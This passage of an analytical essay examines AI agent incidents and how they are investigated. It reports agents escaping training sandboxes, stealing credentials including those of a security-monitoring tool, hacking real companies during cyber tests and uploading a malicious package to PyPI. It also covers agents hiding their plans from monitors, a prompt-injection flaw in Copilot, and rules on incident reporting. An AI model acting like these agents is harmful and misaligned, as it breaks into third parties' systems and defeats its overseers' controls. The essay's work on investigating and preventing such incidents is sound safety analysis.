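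Clearer rules would rank low in the action hierarchy, but one directly addresses the decision of 27 June. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the apparent default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. The rule would still fail if responders concluded, as they may have done in June, that the activity was simply part of a hacking test. OpenAI plans to list unauthorised coordination between agents as a trigger for escalation, which should make that mistake less likely.

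Half an hour may also be too long. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server's credentials appeared on the message board, where any agent could use them, 26 minutes after the server's secrets were first disclosed. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond.

The measures could also weaken each other. On 19 July agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an agent that escapes may be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it. Training against cheating could make the monitors less useful if agents learn to stop writing down their plans, as the model in Baker and colleagues' experiment did. OpenAI can reduce this risk by scoring models on their actions and not on their written reasoning.

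### September and after

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 September, less than four weeks after the company published its plan, a research model reached the internet during training. The model used a configuration error and gained only limited access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

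As a chain of events, this was a new accident, with a different fault and no reported damage like that at Hugging Face. But it was a recurrence in terms of the safety constraint, because an agent in training had again reached the internet when it should not have. The response was much faster this time. OpenAI says that it contained the escape and that the pause in training its most capable models began the same day, whereas in July staff did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after it began.

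OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days. Bonta says it lasted only five, probably because he counts from the announcement on 25 September.

OpenAI used the 11-day pause in training to have teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

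On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which conducted the outside inquiry into the July attack, disclosed further weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. METR and Redwood had found the weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, so they do not show that the repairs OpenAI made during the pause failed. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The tests are meant to find such flaws before an agent uses them, but as long as each search finds another, OpenAI should assume that more remain.

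OpenAI will also need its staff to pass on what they notice. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers in September for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and OpenAI denies that it punished them for raising concerns. Whoever is right, their colleagues may now hesitate to discuss worrying observations with anyone outside their team.

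On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and disclosed only 27 of those cases. The court has yet to test these claims. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that all large AI developers face such risks and that the suit singles out one company. If they do all face these risks, a ruling that changed only OpenAI's procedures would leave the hazard in place at its competitors, and addressing it there would require rules that apply to all large developers.

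## What AI incident investigations are asked to find and allowed to see

OpenAI has not explained why the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in never reached the people leading its July response. An investigator using CAST can ask why, but the company has to be willing or obliged to answer.

Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. In each case the model had internet access it was not supposed to have.

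### Several companies, one tester

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for such cases after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, involving six runs. The models had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told them they had no internet access, but the test environment, run by the security firm Irregular, was connected to the internet.

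In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's systems. In a third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

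Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, once by guessing a password and twice by using login details it found in public records. Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper report. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce it because Gemini had stopped by itself, which Google took to mean that its safety checks had worked.

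Irregular also ran the tests in a separate OpenAI case disclosed on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery. In the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI ran the test in its own sandboxes, and the agents had to break out of them.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the incidents to one test scenario, in which the name its engineers invented for a company matched a real web domain. Anthropic says that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. A shared name explains the Opus 4.7 attack, but not the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The disagreement affects the remedy, because a better check on invented names would not have prevented those two.

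### What "misconfiguration" leaves out

A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what somebody intended. Anthropic uses that word but also blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of what the setting should be. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but it also says that realistic tests sometimes need the internet and plans to agree each test's setup with customers in writing. Testing the connection would reveal the mistake if an engineer had chosen the wrong setting, but if the companies disagreed about whether the connection should be open, an engineer at Irregular could find it open and see nothing wrong.

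Investigators taking a systemic approach would next ask why the same thing happened to several companies. One reason is that the companies used the same supplier, so the apparently separate failures may be one common-cause failure. But each customer could have checked the connection for itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security, and about 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy, but the effort missed tests run by outside firms.

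An investigator would want to know whether any contract said who had to check the network. As with the Milstar satellite, each side may have assumed that the other had done it. Irregular says it usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which could involve thousands of simulations. The investigator would also want to know who set that deadline, whether it left time for checks, and when Google learned about the May intrusions, because a warning then might have led Irregular to close the connection two months earlier.

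Feedback was also weak, because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and did so afterwards. To use invented sample sizes, a random one per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six bad ones, and a random ten per cent would have missed all six more than half the time. A company could easily review transcripts regularly and never see the problem.

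The open connection does not explain what the models did with it either. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript after adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also looked for the origin of this behaviour in its training but found no single root cause.

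They also restarted the research model that had stopped by itself. Most of the time it carried on with the attack, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. Google's confidence in Gemini needs the same kind of test. Whatever the result, Gemini had already entered three companies' systems by the time it stopped.

Anthropic now requires outside testers to block internet access by default when they use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and to verify the block before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task has a solution, state which systems are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. The block is the strongest of these measures, but someone still has to verify it.

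Anthropic tested its monitoring on the incidents and found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The reasoning led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion as the model, that the internet was simulated. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch such cases reliably.

Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching name and plans to check invented names before each run. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had worked with the tester on changes to its processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Meta said it was investigating. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

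### A framework for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives investigators a list of things to look for. It draws on HFACS, a classification that runs from unsafe acts up to organisational influences, and treats an agent's error as the last step in a chain of causes. The PyPI incident can illustrate the three kinds of factor in the framework.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | In the PyPI incident |
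|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, and the software around the model | Training that left the model inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | An open internet connection, and no statement of which systems were off limits |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Treating signs of the real internet as part of a simulation, then uploading the package |

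Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues trace them to the other two kinds of factor. They use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. Listing several kinds of factor also helps investigators find remedies that different people can carry out. If hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, the agent's developer can filter inputs better, and the company using the agent can block the page.

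The framework leaves out the upper half of HFACS, the levels for supervision and the organisation. Nothing in it prompts an investigator to ask about Irregular's deadlines or who was supposed to check the network, so the investigator could stop after recording the open connection as a contextual factor.

Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need activity logs, including the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the material it read. Investigators also need documents on how the developer built and changed the system, and details of each tool the agent could use, such as what the tool permitted and what errors occurred. The developer should include some of this in the incident report and keep the more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it. In serious cases, the developer should also let investigators run the same version of the model again.

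Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported before Microsoft fixed it. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Nobody could tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had distinguished them and obeyed the hidden commands anyway, and those faults need different remedies. Anthropic's experience supports the request for access to the model, because rerunning Mythos 5 led the company to change its explanation of its own incident.

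Logs also have to be kept until somebody looks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic normally keeps customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it still had the test transcripts. If the same incident had happened on a customer's account under the 30-day rule, the record would have been deleted by February or March.

Even a complete set of these records would mostly show what the agent did and what it ran on. To learn why nobody had checked the connection, an investigator would need the contract between Anthropic and Irregular, the messages arranging the tests, and interviews with the staff involved. Public databases contain even less. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an AI-generated entry, gives misconfiguration as the cause, which was the company's own explanation in July.

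### What the rules require

Ezell and colleagues wrote while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was in its third draft. Under that draft, developers would report the chain of events behind a serious incident and carry out a root cause analysis, but the EU had not said how to do one. The final Code of July 2025 kept both requirements. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined.

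California and New York have passed laws on the same subject. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | First report due | What the developer must explain | Organisational causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events, a root cause analysis, the response, and any related pattern such as near misses | Not expressly required |
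| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | Not required |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 | Not required |

The Code goes furthest, but its root cause analysis centres on the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. A developer could probably satisfy it by reporting the prompt, the open connection and the model's faulty reasoning. But a determined regulator could treat the missing network check as a failed safeguard and ask why it was missing. The European Commission would have some means of finding out, because the AI Act lets it demand documents and access to a model.

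The American laws require little more than a notification. This is reasonable for a report due within days, before anyone knows the organisational causes, but neither law requires a fuller investigation later. SB 53 also covers few incidents. With some exceptions, an incident is reportable only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On a plain reading, the intrusions during Irregular's tests would not qualify, so the public learned of them only because companies chose to disclose them or a newspaper found out.

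### Investigators who need an invitation

Outsiders examined the Hugging Face break-in on terms OpenAI had agreed to. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

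The team's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training, so the team could not investigate why nobody passed on what OpenAI staff had noticed in late May. The team was asked to study the agents' behaviour, and it could do that well within these limits. But even excellent investigators could not have produced a CAST analysis with this scope.

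The investigators also say they knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any inquiry that depends on an invitation will face some form of this pressure, which outsiders can't easily see.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to make such inquiries routine. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers. Its researchers would want to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, a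 developer could remove parts of the training data to see how they had affected the model.

METR's questions about causes mostly concern training: which training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address its origin. STAMP can't answer these questions by itself. Interviews could also reveal the deadlines and divided responsibilities behind an incident, but investigators would have to ask about them.

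Anthropic has accepted broader terms than OpenAI did. Its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic still had to consent, and the agreement gives METR no power over Irregular's other customers.

Air accident investigators can investigate without an invitation, and international standards give them independence and unhampered access to the wreckage, flight recorders and other relevant material. Their standard report format includes a section on the organisations involved and how they were managed. In the United States, the NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers help with the technical work, but the agency writes the report and decides what to publish, subject to legal protection for trade secrets. Through this process,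 the public learned that Uber had no safety division and that its supervisors rarely watched the recordings of its drivers.

Such powers do not guarantee a systemic explanation. The NTSB had them when it named the Baron pilot's hand movement as the probable cause. An agency for AI would also need people who can run and interpret large models, and few governments employ many such people. Bonta's lawsuit may bring out some of OpenAI's internal documents, but its purpose is to establish liability, which gives the people involved good reason to say as little as possible.

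The dispute about Irregular's tests would be easier for an investigator with legal powers to resolve. Anthropic counts three scenarios where Irregular counts one, and each company controls its own records. An investigator who could demand the test configurations from Irregular and all its customers could find out which count is right, and whether any of the companies had noticed the open connection before July.
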